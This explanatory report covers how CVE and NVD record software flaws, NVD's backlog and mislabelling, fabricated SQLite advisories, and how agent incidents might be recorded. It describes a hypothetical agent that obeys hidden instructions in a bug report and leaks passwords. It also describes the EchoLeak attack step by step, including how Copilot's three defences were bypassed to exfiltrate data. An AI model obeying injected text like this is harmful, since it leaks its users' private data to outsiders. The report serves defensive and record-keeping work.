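# Building a trustworthy record of AI agent security incidents

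## How software flaws are recorded, and what counts as an AI agent incident

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of known security flaws in software and hardware, each with its own number. The list dates from 1999. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains it with sponsorship from the US government. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which builds on the CVE list by adding severity scores, product names and other details to some entries. Vendors, security teams and makers of scanning tools rely on both to agree on which flaw they are discussing and to decide what to fix first.

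An AI agent is a newer kind of software in which a language model uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by running commands or sending messages. Some agent failures are ordinary programming mistakes and fit the existing lists of software flaws well. Others involve no faulty code, and some do damage without any attacker. How well the lists can record such cases depends on how they currently work, which is easiest to see from a single entry.

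### One flaw in curl, from discovery to patch

curl is a free program for transferring data across networks, and many other applications use its code library. On 8 March 2026 Daniel Wade reported a flaw to the curl project. The project's public notice, or advisory, curl's *use after free in SMB connection reuse* (2026), explains the mistake. When curl made a second request to the same host over SMB, a protocol for sharing files, it followed a pointer to memory that it had already released. It measured the text it found there and, if the text was short enough, copied it into the outgoing message. Anything sensitive that the application had put in that memory in the meantime could leak to the other computer.

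The flaw got its number, CVE-2026-3805, on the day of the report because curl is itself a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign CVE numbers and publish the records. Many CNAs are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA whose remit best fits the product, often the vendor, the first opportunity to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must judge whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another CNA to number it. For products whose vendor is not a CNA, MITRE is the assigner of last resort and accepts requests from the vendor or, failing that, from the person who found the flaw.

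Stefan Eissing wrote the fix. On 11 March, three days after the report, the project released curl 8.19.0 together with the advisory, and the CVE record appeared the same morning. Under the rules, a CNA must publish a record within 72 hours of disclosing its number. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe the flaw in prose and cite at least one public source. CNAs normally take the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of kinds of flaw. The curl advisory gives the type as CWE-416, "Use After Free", the affected versions as 8.13.0 to 8.18.0, and the severity as medium. It advises users to upgrade, apply the patch themselves or stop using SMB transfers.

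Enrichment comes next. This is the work of adding scores, product names and labels to a bare record. NVD describes how its staff go about it:

1. They read and tag the sources that the record cites, and search the web for others.
2. They choose a CWE label from a shortened version of the catalogue.
3. They assign a score under CVSS, a system that rates severity from 0 to 10, if nobody has yet done so.
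4. They write a machine-readable statement of the affected products, which scanning tools can compare with an organisation's own inventory.
5. A second experienced team member checks the result.

NIST now aims to do this only for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that meets the government's definition of critical. The entries it completes also have defects.

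Other bodies, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* calls Authorized Data Publishers, can also add information to a record. The US cybersecurity agency CISA is one. For the curl flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-3805 Detail* (2026) attributes the CWE label to CISA. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-3805* (2026) shows that one update on the afternoon of 11 March added both the label and a CVSS score of 7.5, or "High". The standard product name was added a day later.

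Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, sent out its own notice and repaired packages on 11 March, before the score had appeared. Ubuntu's *curl vulnerabilities* (2026) lists only release 25.10 as exposed to this flaw, because the two older releases it covers carry copies of curl that predate the affected version range. Fedora, another version of Linux, took longer. Macku's tracking entry, *CVE-2026-3805 curl* (2026), opened on 10 April, and the repair reached users of Fedora 44 on 25 April. Both distributors fixed the older copy of curl they already shipped instead of moving to 8.19.0. A scanner that checks only curl's version number would therefore report a repaired machine as vulnerable, so anyone checking a machine needs the distributors' notices as well as the CVE record.

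The parties also disagreed about how severe the flaw was. The curl project was concerned about a data leak but considered one extremely hard to cause, and called the risk minimal. The 7.5 score is based on no loss of confidentiality and a severe loss of availability, which in practice means a crash. Ubuntu warned that the flaw could cause a crash and possibly let an attacker run arbitrary code. These are all judgements about what could happen rather than reports of actual events.

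### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit, attack and incident

A weakness is a type of flaw, such as use after free, that can occur in many products. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines it as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular product, such as the mistake in curl 8.13.0 to 8.18.0. An exploit is a working method, often code, for taking advantage of a vulnerability, and an attack is an attempt to do so against a real target. An incident is an event that happened, rather than a flaw that could be exploited. The curl history notes a proof-of-concept exploit, but OpenCVE shows no entry for the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, so the record includes no known attack or incident.

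The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability" (the secrecy of data, its correctness, or the working of the system). The second is "a set of conditions or behaviors" that makes it possible to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. An older CVE definition, which NVD reproduces, was narrower. It covered weaknesses in "computational logic (e.g., code)", which would usually be fixed by changing the code.

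The newer wording matters for agents because an agent can break its owner's policy even when its code runs as written. The current rules also forbid a CNA from basing its decision solely on the type of technology, with artificial intelligence given as an example. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should lean towards assigning a number. The rules therefore do not exclude agents, but vendors and researchers dispute how far the definition covers the attack most specific to agents.

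### A bug report with hidden instructions

That attack is prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

Suppose a company uses an agent to sort bug reports on a public website. The agent can read the reports, open files in the company's private code repository and post public replies. A stranger files a report about a crash and includes an instruction to copy the contents of a password file into the reply, in text that the website does not display to human readers. The agent reads the whole report and follows the hidden instruction. The stranger takes the password from the public reply and uses it to download the company's customer records.

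A full account of this would have four parts:

| What to record | In the example | What an entry would need |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The model does not reliably separate its developer's instructions from a stranger's text | A general description of the flaw and its causes |
| Vulnerability | The sorting product lets one agent read public reports, open private files and post replies | Vendor, product, versions, remedy |
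| Attack | The stranger's report, filed on Tuesday | Date, target, method, the hidden text |
| Incident | The theft of the password and the customer records | Who lost what, when, and how anyone knows |

Any of these can occur without the next. If a researcher had planted the text in a test copy of the product, it would have been a demonstrated capability, meaning proof that the attack works, with no victim. The attack would have happened without a theft if the company had kept its passwords out of the agent's reach. The remedies also differ. The vendor can take away the agent's access to private files, but the company must still change its password and warn its customers.

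The theft also happened in one running copy of the product. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, calls such a copy an instance and compares it to a particular car, as opposed to the make and model. CVE records describe the product, which is the make and model in this comparison. With agents, much of the danger comes from what each customer has connected to its own copy, and a CVE record has no required field for that.

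Vulnerabilities can also be hard to count. If three vendors sell agents of this kind built on the same language model, attackers plant forty such reports, and two companies lose data, there are one weakness, forty attacks and two incidents, but the number of vulnerabilities depends on a technical judgement. Under the CVE rules, when products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each gets its own CVE number if there is a secure way to use that functionality. If there isn't, they all share one number. This example therefore has three vulnerabilities if the vendors could have built safely on the model, and one if nobody could. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate numbers.

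The choice of label is also unsettled. MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from developer directives. It lists "prompt injection" as an alternate, "attack-oriented" term that applies whether the attempt works through this weakness or another. According to the entry, indirect prompt injection, the kind in the bug report, may have a different root cause, such as misplaced trust in a third-party source. A second analyst might label the same theft CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, because a bug sorter had no need to open password files. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a grouping published in April 2026, lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250. Only four of the 17 weaknesses in that grouping are specific to AI, and MITRE acknowledges there that attacks on AI remain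 hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit.

One real example is CVE-2024-3303, a record in the public database GCVE. It describes a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that allowed an attacker to use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs). The record gives the affected versions and the label CWE-1427, but the CVE rules did not require it to include whether anyone had lost data this way. In November 2026 CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 vulnerabilities under the same label. Analysts can reasonably file an indirect injection under a different label, so this count is a poor guide to how many such flaws people have found, let alone how often attackers have used them.

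### Lists of flaws and lists of events

An incident database has one entry per event, even if nobody can name the flaw behind it, whereas a vulnerability database has one entry per flaw, usually from the vendor or a researcher, even if the flaw never harms anyone. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, collect news reports of things that went wrong with AI of every kind, including agents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, about four per incident. The database's standard fields include the alleged deployer, the system and the parties harmed or nearly harmed. Fields for the cause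 of the failure are optional, and contributors fill them in unevenly.

The word "incident" is also broader in these collections than in the definition above. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near-harms, and the OECD monitor also includes hazards, meaning potential dangers. This breadth affects counts. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve concerned individual people. Three were safety tests in which the testers had drawn out the harmful replies, so they demonstrated a capability but involved no realized harm, meaning harm that a real party suffered. The last three were composite accounts covering many people, and largely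 because of them the estimated number of harms for the year ranged from about 10,000 to 110,000. Because the entries come from the news, sudden, dramatic events reported in English are also over-represented. A password stolen through a bug report would probably enter such a database only if a journalist heard of it.

### Warning, learning and forecasting

People want records of failures for three purposes, and a record that works well for one may be of little use for the others.

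To warn users, a record must come out quickly and give exact product names, versions and remedies. The curl record warned users within three days of the report, with no victims to describe and before anyone had settled the severity. An entry that comes out a month late or omits the affected versions fails to warn users properly, however thorough it is otherwise.

Learning from failures requires knowing how they happened. For the bug-sorting agent, that means knowing what the agent could read, which permissions it had, what the hidden text contained, and whether any safeguard or human reviewer came between the instruction and the reply. A few cases described in this detail can be enough to change how engineers build the next product. It does little harm if they take months to write up or if many similar cases never become known.

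Those missing cases matter a great deal for forecasting. Software security already has a kind of forecast in EPSS, a system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given vulnerability. OpenCVE shows the curl flaw with an EPSS score below 1%. To predict incidents involving agents, a forecaster would need the dates of the events themselves, definitions that stay the same from year to year, and some idea of what share of events gets reported. The forecaster would also need a measure of exposure, the amount of agent use in which an incident could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much agents are used, and how often each use causes harm. For example, if companies give their agents twice as many bug reports next year and thefts double, the risk per report has stayed the same. The count may even fall while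 thefts rise if newspapers lose interest in covering them.

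## The National Vulnerability Database: missing, wrong and invented entries

The NVD has been recording software flaws since 2005, so its defects can guide anyone planning a record of agent failures. By the summer of 2026, tens of thousands of its entries lacked enrichment, some had a CWE label that the evidence contradicted, and a batch of new entries described flaws that did not exist. These problems have different causes and do not all affect agents the same way.

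### How the backlog arose

Contractors enrich NVD records, and until early 2024 they generally kept up with new submissions. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), they fell behind because their contract lapsed and the database lost a subsidy. Only a small business could hold the contract, so it could not be renewed after a larger company bought the contractor in January 2021. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but still had no replacement when the contract lapsed in February 2024. CISA had also ended its financial support, worth nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, or about half of the database's funding. The division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more money. Enrichment nearly stopped for more than a month before NIST's leadership transferred funds for a new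 contract.

NIST signed that contract in May 2024 and announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June. The inspectors calculated that analysts needed to finish about 6,200 records a month to meet the deadline, and that a fully trained team with no other duties could have finished about 5,300. NIST's team had other duties and was not fully trained until November. It never finished more than 5,000 records in a month, and by the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

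Growth in submissions made recovery harder. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Its analysts enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The inspectors expected the total for 2026 to exceed 60,000. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it had already passed 67,000 by 18 September.

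Analysts spent about 80% of their time scoring severity and writing the machine-readable statement of affected products. The product statement takes longer. Vendors who try to supply one often get the format wrong, so analysts have to rewrite it, and requests to change the dictionary of standard product names arrive by email. CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024 but stopped writing product statements that December, partly because they took so long. NIST is now the only government source for them.

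The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General doubted that NIST's severity scores were worth the effort. It had three of its own specialists score a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two of them scoring each one independently. Of the 69 vulnerabilities that both managed to score, the two agreed on every component for only eight, or 12%. This is a strict test, because people can disagree about one component and still arrive at similar totals. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that a second person checks every score. Even so, the result fits the curl case, in which the project called the risk minimal while the CVE record showed a score of 7.5. Nearly 80% of organisations submitting CVE records were already including a score by August 2025, and the office recommended that NIST rescore as little as possible.

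NIST and CISA used the same contractor but did not coordinate their programmes, and the inspectors found at least 21,000 instances in which both agencies had completed the same task for the same vulnerability. The inspectors also considered one weekday a reasonable deadline for NVD analysis of vulnerabilities that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws. NIST missed that deadline for 34% of 226 vulnerabilities that still lacked analysis when CISA added them.

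### What NIST changed in April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritizes the three groups described earlier (exploited flaws, federal software and critical software). Every other new record still appears in the database, but NIST marks it as not scheduled for immediate enrichment. NIST also moved the old backlog (all unenriched records that the NVD published before 1 March 2026) into the "Not Scheduled" category. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) describes the change as the end of a two-year struggle.

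NIST made two smaller changes at the same time. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one, and it re-examines an altered record only if it knows the alteration materially affects the enrichment. Users can email NIST to request any of this work, and staff will do it as resources allow.

An unscheduled record still has whatever the CNA supplied, and CISA may add a CWE label and a score. The machine-readable product statement is the part most likely to be missing, so a company that owns the affected software might get no alert from its scanner.

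Records are least likely to be complete for software that the federal government does not use, that does not meet the definition of critical, and that has no known attacks against it. A study of only the enriched records will therefore overrepresent software the federal government uses and flaws that have been exploited. A comparison between 2023 and 2027 would partly measure the change in NIST's policy.

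NIST is considering larger changes. On 12 August 2026 it published a request for information with 30 questions about how to modernise the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In one set of questions, NIST asked whether the present identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an environment shaped by AI (ANSI, 2026, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*). It also asked which tasks AI could take over and which should stay under human review (TechInformed, *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*). The comment period ended on 13 October. NIST already has two projects under way: a revision of its product-naming standard, and V-etalon, an AI tool to help with enrichment (NIST, *Shaping the NVD for the Future*).

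CISA published its own plan, a "quality era" framework for the CVE Program, on 22 September. It covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Mascellino notes that it lists possible measures but sets no targets or deadlines. Two of these measures are the share of records that meet defined quality criteria and how often records need correction after publication. The second could easily mislead, because a low correction rate may mean either that the records are good or that nobody has checked them.

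The CVE Program's *CVE DQAF*, a working document on data quality, starts by listing the tasks people use CVE data for, because "a record is only good or bad relative to someone’s use of it".

### An audit of 15,556 labels

Enriched records can be wrong as well as incomplete. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) audited the CWE labels on 15,556 open-source software vulnerabilities disclosed between 2017 and 2026. Each vulnerability had a public fix commit, the recorded change to the source code that repaired the flaw.

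Software trained to assign labels from past NVD records would learn the NVD's mistakes, so it could not be used to find them. The researchers instead built CWEAgent, which uses language models and MITRE's own definitions. It converts each of the 842 CWE entries that MITRE allows for labelling into a form with eight fields, including the root cause, the conditions that trigger the flaw, the security property it breaks, and the similar weaknesses that people confuse with it.

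For each vulnerability, one language-model agent gathers the advisory, the patch and the affected code, then fills in the same form. A second agent rules out the CWE entries with dissimilar forms, scores each remaining candidate from 0 to 100 and selects the best. If the evidence does not distinguish the leading candidates, the second agent requests more details, such as whether the patch changed a size calculation or only a bounds check. The process runs for at most three rounds. A different company's language model, called the Arbitrator, then judges whether the NVD's label fits the evidence.

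The researchers tested the two parts separately. For the labelling part, they chose 100 vulnerabilities where two of them agreed that the NVD's label was clearly right. CWEAgent gave exactly the same label for 85 and a defensible one for another seven. A larger language model given a single prompt gave the same label as the NVD for 74. This test was fairly easy because the researchers had removed all the disputed cases. They tested the Arbitrator on 100 cases with a known answer, including 50 confirmed mislabels, and it got 90% right.

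The full audit gave these results:

| Verdict on the NVD's label | Records | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same label as CWEAgent's | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| Overlaps with CWEAgent's label, for example by being broader | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| Different, but defensible | 990 | 6.36% |
| Evidence contradicts it | 564 | 3.63% |
| NVD right, CWEAgent wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

On these figures, the NVD's label was right or defensible for about 96% of the records. The second and third lines, 31.37% together, are labels that a reasonable analyst could choose, and the last line consists of the tool's own mistakes, so the first line does not mean that half of the NVD's labels are wrong.

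Part of the mismatch was also unavoidable, because about 16% of the records carried broad labels that CWEAgent could not choose. MITRE discourages or prohibits these labels, such as "Improper Input Validation", for this purpose. Use after free, the label on the curl flaw, matched exactly in only 22% of cases but was exact or defensible in 93%, because the catalogue has several valid levels of detail for that kind of mistake.

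Two of the researchers then checked all 564 contradicted labels by hand and confirmed that 434 were wrong, which is 2.8% of the sample. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the Arbitrator had missed 16% of the known mislabels in its test and did not check labels where CWEAgent and the NVD agreed, although both could have been wrong.

The audit is also relevant to NIST's plans for AI enrichment. In 2,944 cases the Arbitrator accepted only one of the two labels, and the NVD's was the right one about four times out of five. Replacing the analysts' labels with the tool's would therefore have made the database less accurate. Nong and colleagues propose the tool as an aid to human reviewers, and estimate that one copy could clear the labelling backlog within a few months. But labelling is a small part of enrichment, and analysts would still have to produce the severity scores and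 product statements that take up 80% of their time.

### A label for the consequence instead of the cause

The record for CVE-2026-26014 has a plausible but incorrect label. The flaw is in software that encrypts messages with AES-GCM, which also attaches a short tag to each message so that the recipient can detect forgeries. Each message needs a nonce, a number that must be used only once with a given key. The software picked nonces at random, so two messages could get the same one.

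The tag is a checksum, calculated with a secret authentication key and then masked by a value that depends on the encryption key and the nonce. When two messages share a nonce, they also share the mask. An attacker can combine the two tags to cancel out the mask, which leaves an equation whose only unknown is the authentication key. Solving it narrows the key down to a few candidates, and with the right one the attacker can forge messages that the recipient will accept.

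The cause is the repeated nonce, which has its own entry in the catalogue, CWE-323. The NVD labelled the flaw CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information", which describes the consequence. The record's description mentions nonce reuse, so the analyst had the information needed to label it correctly. A developer who relied on the label might look for code that reveals secrets, when the fix is to stop nonces from repeating. Researchers who relied on it would leave the case out of their counts of nonce-reuse flaws and wrongly include it in their counts of information leaks.

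This was the most common of six patterns among the confirmed mislabels:

| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Consequence in place of cause | 23.1% | Nonce reuse labelled as information exposure |
| Right family, wrong member | 21.3% | Reading past the end of a buffer labelled as writing past it |
| Wrong interpreter for injected input | 19.5% | Execution of Python code labelled as injection into a database query |
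| Confusion between kinds of access control | 15.3% | Linking accounts by email address alone labelled as missing authentication |
| Discouraged label from the wrong branch of the catalogue | 10.3% | Missing input check labelled as "Business Logic Errors" |
| Correct label plus an unsupported one | 7.8% | Cross-site scripting also labelled as command injection |

A few errors, involving files and paths, fitted none of the patterns. The patterns do not lead to simple corrections, because the 434 errors involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and nearly all of them occurred only once. Four in five errors put the flaw in the wrong family of weaknesses, so even broad totals by family contain some of these errors.

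Several of the errors came from the NVD's process rather than from a misreading of the evidence. The NVD's shortened catalogue has no entry for heap-based buffer overflows, so the NVD files them under out-of-bounds writes, which may explain why some out-of-bounds reads were labelled as writes. One record had the correct label when it was published, but enrichment added a wrong one three days later. Enrichment would have helped the record with the Python error, but none was scheduled, so nobody at the NVD looked at its label again.

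Labels for critical vulnerabilities were no better than those for medium-severity ones, so severity doesn't show which labels to trust. Which organisation assigned the CVE number is a better guide. Among the 15 CNAs with the most records, exact matches ranged from 39% for Red Hat to 84% for Wordfence. Some of that gap probably comes from the kinds of flaws each one handles, because cross-site scripting is much easier to label exactly than a memory error.

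Nong and colleagues also conclude that labels have become worse over time, with the share of contradicted labels rising from 1–3% in 2017 and 2018 to 3–6% from 2021 onwards. The trend is less clear in the yearly figures. The share was highest in 2019, at 6.06%, and the 3.09% for 2026 is not far above the 2.46% for 2018.

### Fifty-four invented flaws

In late July 2026, someone published 55 vulnerability advisories in a new GitHub repository. Many concerned SQLite, a small database engine embedded in other programs, and several soon had CVE numbers and severity scores as high as 9.8. Berger (2026) reported in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that researchers at the software security company JFrog had found 54 of the 55 to be fabricated. The other described a real bug, but its CVE record contained unverified details.

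Berger sets out the checks for six of the SQLite advisories. The researchers downloaded the exact versions of the source code that the advisories cited, compiled them in isolation, and ran each advisory's demonstration attack with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked, and three failed before they reached the code in question, because SQLite could not parse the input. The technical details were wrong as well:

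- CVE-2026-51302 blamed a function that SQLite's developers did not add until mid-2025, long after the version it cited.
- CVE-2026-51296 pointed to lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines.
- CVE-2026-51303 credited version 3.51.3 with a fix in a file that had not changed since version 3.51.2.

This is strong evidence that the six flaws are not real. The evidence that AI wrote the advisories is weaker because it rests mainly on GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. A person could have invented the same details, although a language model can produce 55 advisories full of plausible function names much faster.

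The advisories got through because nobody had to reproduce the flaws. MITRE's public form does not verify submitters' identities and lets them propose a severity score. The NVD soon listed the flaws as critical, and CISA also rated them critical in its enrichment data. Red Hat first gave CVE-2026-51302 the maximum score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6 the next day.

Berger partly blames the NVD's backlog, arguing that its analysts used to serve as a check on bad entries. But his findings suggest that faster enrichment would not have been enough. At least three of the six fake records already had machine-readable version data, which helps make an entry look reliable. NVD analysts also work from published sources and do not compile the software or test the attack.

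Removing the entries took more effort than creating them. A post on the SQLite User Forum (2026) complained that MITRE apparently accepts a CVE from anybody without validation but requires validation before removing one. According to the same post, staff at SUSE, a Linux company, had run many of the advisories through the AI model Claude, which also classified them as fabricated. Coopersmith wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026) that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis. If the batch included the advisory based on a real bug, that record was lost too.

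This quick correction was possible because anyone could obtain SQLite's old source code, count the lines in a file and run the supposed attack.

### What the CVE Program proposes

On the same day, 30 July, the CVE Program held an online forum about using AI to find vulnerabilities. More than 700 people registered. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), most participants who described their experience reported a large rise in the number of reports, with more duplicates and false positives. Several said that obviously careless AI reports were becoming rarer, and that wrong reports now often look professional. Others had seen better demonstrations of attacks and clearer writing. The organisers treated the survey as a trial run, and people with heavy workloads may have been more likely to attend, so the survey is better evidence of what kinds of problems exist than of how common they are.

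At the forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a tool in development that checks whether the files and functions mentioned in a report exist in the project, then prepares a summary for a human maintainer. At least two of the six SQLite fakes named functions missing from the version they cited, so MINT might have caught them. Other speakers wanted reporters to supply a working demonstration, a test and, where possible, a patch. Erick Galinkin of the chip company Nvidia warned that language models tend to exaggerate severity when asked for a single score, and do better when they assess each component of CVSS in turn.

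Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that models are better at detecting vulnerable code than at choosing its CWE label, and that they often pick the wrong label within the right family. His test data used labels from the NVD, which he acknowledged may contain errors. Some of the models' apparent mistakes could therefore come from errors in those labels.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* goes further than the forum, which ended without clear agreement on broader reform. For an initial six months, the pilot will let leading AI companies assign CVE IDs to flaws that their models find in other organisations' products. The companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and include a complete CWE label. They may not assign IDs to flaws in the products of vendors that are CNAs. They must contact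 other vendors first, and can publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has published.

The evidence requirement adds a check that the SQLite advisories did not go through, but it applies only to the companies in the pilot, not to anonymous people using MITRE's public form. The 72-hour limit may also be hard on volunteer projects. Speakers at the forum described maintainers with few resources and a growing backlog of reports, and Daniel Larson of CISA said that overloaded suppliers may struggle to validate findings in time.

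### Which defects carry over to agents

Missing product data matters most for agents that people install themselves. These have version numbers, and a scanner needs a product statement to find them, just as it does for curl. A hosted agent runs on its vendor's servers, and the vendor can change the model, instructions or tools for every customer overnight. The customer has no installed version to compare with a list, so a product statement would be of little use, even though it is the field that takes NVD analysts the longest. The dates on which the service was vulnerable would be much more useful.

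NIST's priorities could also delay its analysis of agent flaws. A flaw in a small company's agent will not get priority unless the federal government uses the product, the product counts as critical software, or someone discovers an attack that exploits the flaw. Attacks through hidden text may be hard to discover because the text can arrive in an ordinary email and the agent's response may look like normal work.

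Analysts are likely to disagree about severity at least as much for agents. The bug-sorting agent described earlier was dangerous because it could open a file of passwords. At another company, the same product might have access to nothing valuable. A single CVSS score cannot be right for both customers, however well analysts apply the scoring rules.

Agents also make the most common labelling error more likely, because people usually discover an agent failure through its consequence, such as a leaked file or a deleted record. One of the audit's examples, CVE-2024-25639, describes an AI application that displayed a model's output without making it safe, so hidden instructions in a web document could run a script on the user's page. The CNA correctly labelled the flaw as cross-site scripting. During enrichment, the NVD added "Command Injection", although the flaw involved no system command.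 There is a separate dispute over whether prompt injection should itself count as the weakness.

The auditors could settle such questions because they had the fix commits. For the buffer error in the table, the CVE description mentioned only a "heap buffer overflow", but the patch and the output of a memory checker showed that the program was reading past the end of the buffer. Vendors of hosted agents seldom publish a patch, and they may fix the problem without changing code, by rewriting the model's instructions, adding a filter, retraining the model or removing a permission.

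Suppose the vendor of the bug-sorting agent announces only that it has "improved protections against malicious content". Removing the agent's access to private files would support CWE-250, the label for unnecessary privileges, while changing how the product separates instructions from reports would support CWE-1427, which covers weaknesses in that separation. An outsider cannot tell which change the vendor made, so an auditor would have to accept either label as defensible. Nong and colleagues caution that their error rates may not apply to closed-source software or to flaws known only from an advisory.

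Open-source agents are easier to check. The audit included 102 records for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. CWEAgent's label exactly matched the NVD's on 44% of them, slightly less than for the whole sample, and the Arbitrator found that the evidence contradicted only one label. This suggests that the existing system labels agent flaws about as well as other flaws when the code and the fix are public. The sample would not have included failures that no code change can repair, so we can learn little about them from this result.

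Many large vendors of hosted agents assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, so an invented report about one is less likely to become a CVE record through MITRE's form. But if a false record did appear, outsiders could not test it as JFrog did, because they cannot go back to last month's version of the service. A failed attack proves little if the vendor may have changed the model since. A researcher who found a real flaw may also be unable to demonstrate it after the vendor silently fixes it, and only the vendor could then confirm or deny that it existed.

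## EchoLeak: whether a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability

On 11 June 2025 Microsoft published a CVE record for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. The researchers who found it named it EchoLeak. The flaw let an outsider steal a company's internal information by sending one email to an employee. The email contained written instructions rather than malicious code, and Copilot's language model followed them.

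Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so outsiders cannot inspect the faulty version or the repair. EchoLeak still received a CVE number, a CWE label and a severity score. Many similar findings get none of these, and security specialists disagree about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. Anyone counting agent failures has to decide whether it is, because that determines which cases enter the records and how many entries each one produces.

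### How the attack worked

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the emails, files and chat messages that the employee can open, then gives the relevant passages to a language model along with the question. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can put text in front of it by sending an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how his team, then the research department of the company Aim Security, took advantage of this:

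1. The attacker emails an employee. The message asks the reader to collect sensitive information and put it in a web address, and it covers many workplace topics so that Copilot is likely to retrieve it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot's search finds the email as well as internal documents, and the model receives all of them together.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's address contains the confidential information.
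4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address to the attacker's server.

This is called a zero-click attack because the employee does not have to open a link or approve anything.

Microsoft had three defences against such attacks, and all of them failed. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, but the email never mentioned AI and read like a request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The Copilot web page also blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any address, so an image request could reach an outside site through that service.

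Ravia argues that the boundary that failed was between the outsider's email and the company's internal data. He calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The three defences looked for suspicious incoming text and blocked some of the ways data could get out, but none of them enforced that boundary directly.

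According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the team reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything. It is less clear what the company changed. Reddy and Gujral mention that some links and images were removed from incoming content. They also mention new options for restricting Copilot's use of outside communications, but describe these only as reported.

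They also call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection was used to take data from an AI system in commercial use. Only the researchers are known to have carried out the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is a demonstrated capability with no known realized harm. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary on Ravia's post, describes the method as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In his view, the danger arises whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

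### Cause and severity in the CVE record

The record describes the flaw in one sentence, as "Ai command injection" that an unauthorised attacker could use to disclose information over a network. It does not mention the email, the failed defences or the Teams service. As reproduced by GCVE (2025), the record has no version number and carries a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Its product statement covers every version of Copilot, including the repaired one, and the record does not give the dates when the service was vulnerable.

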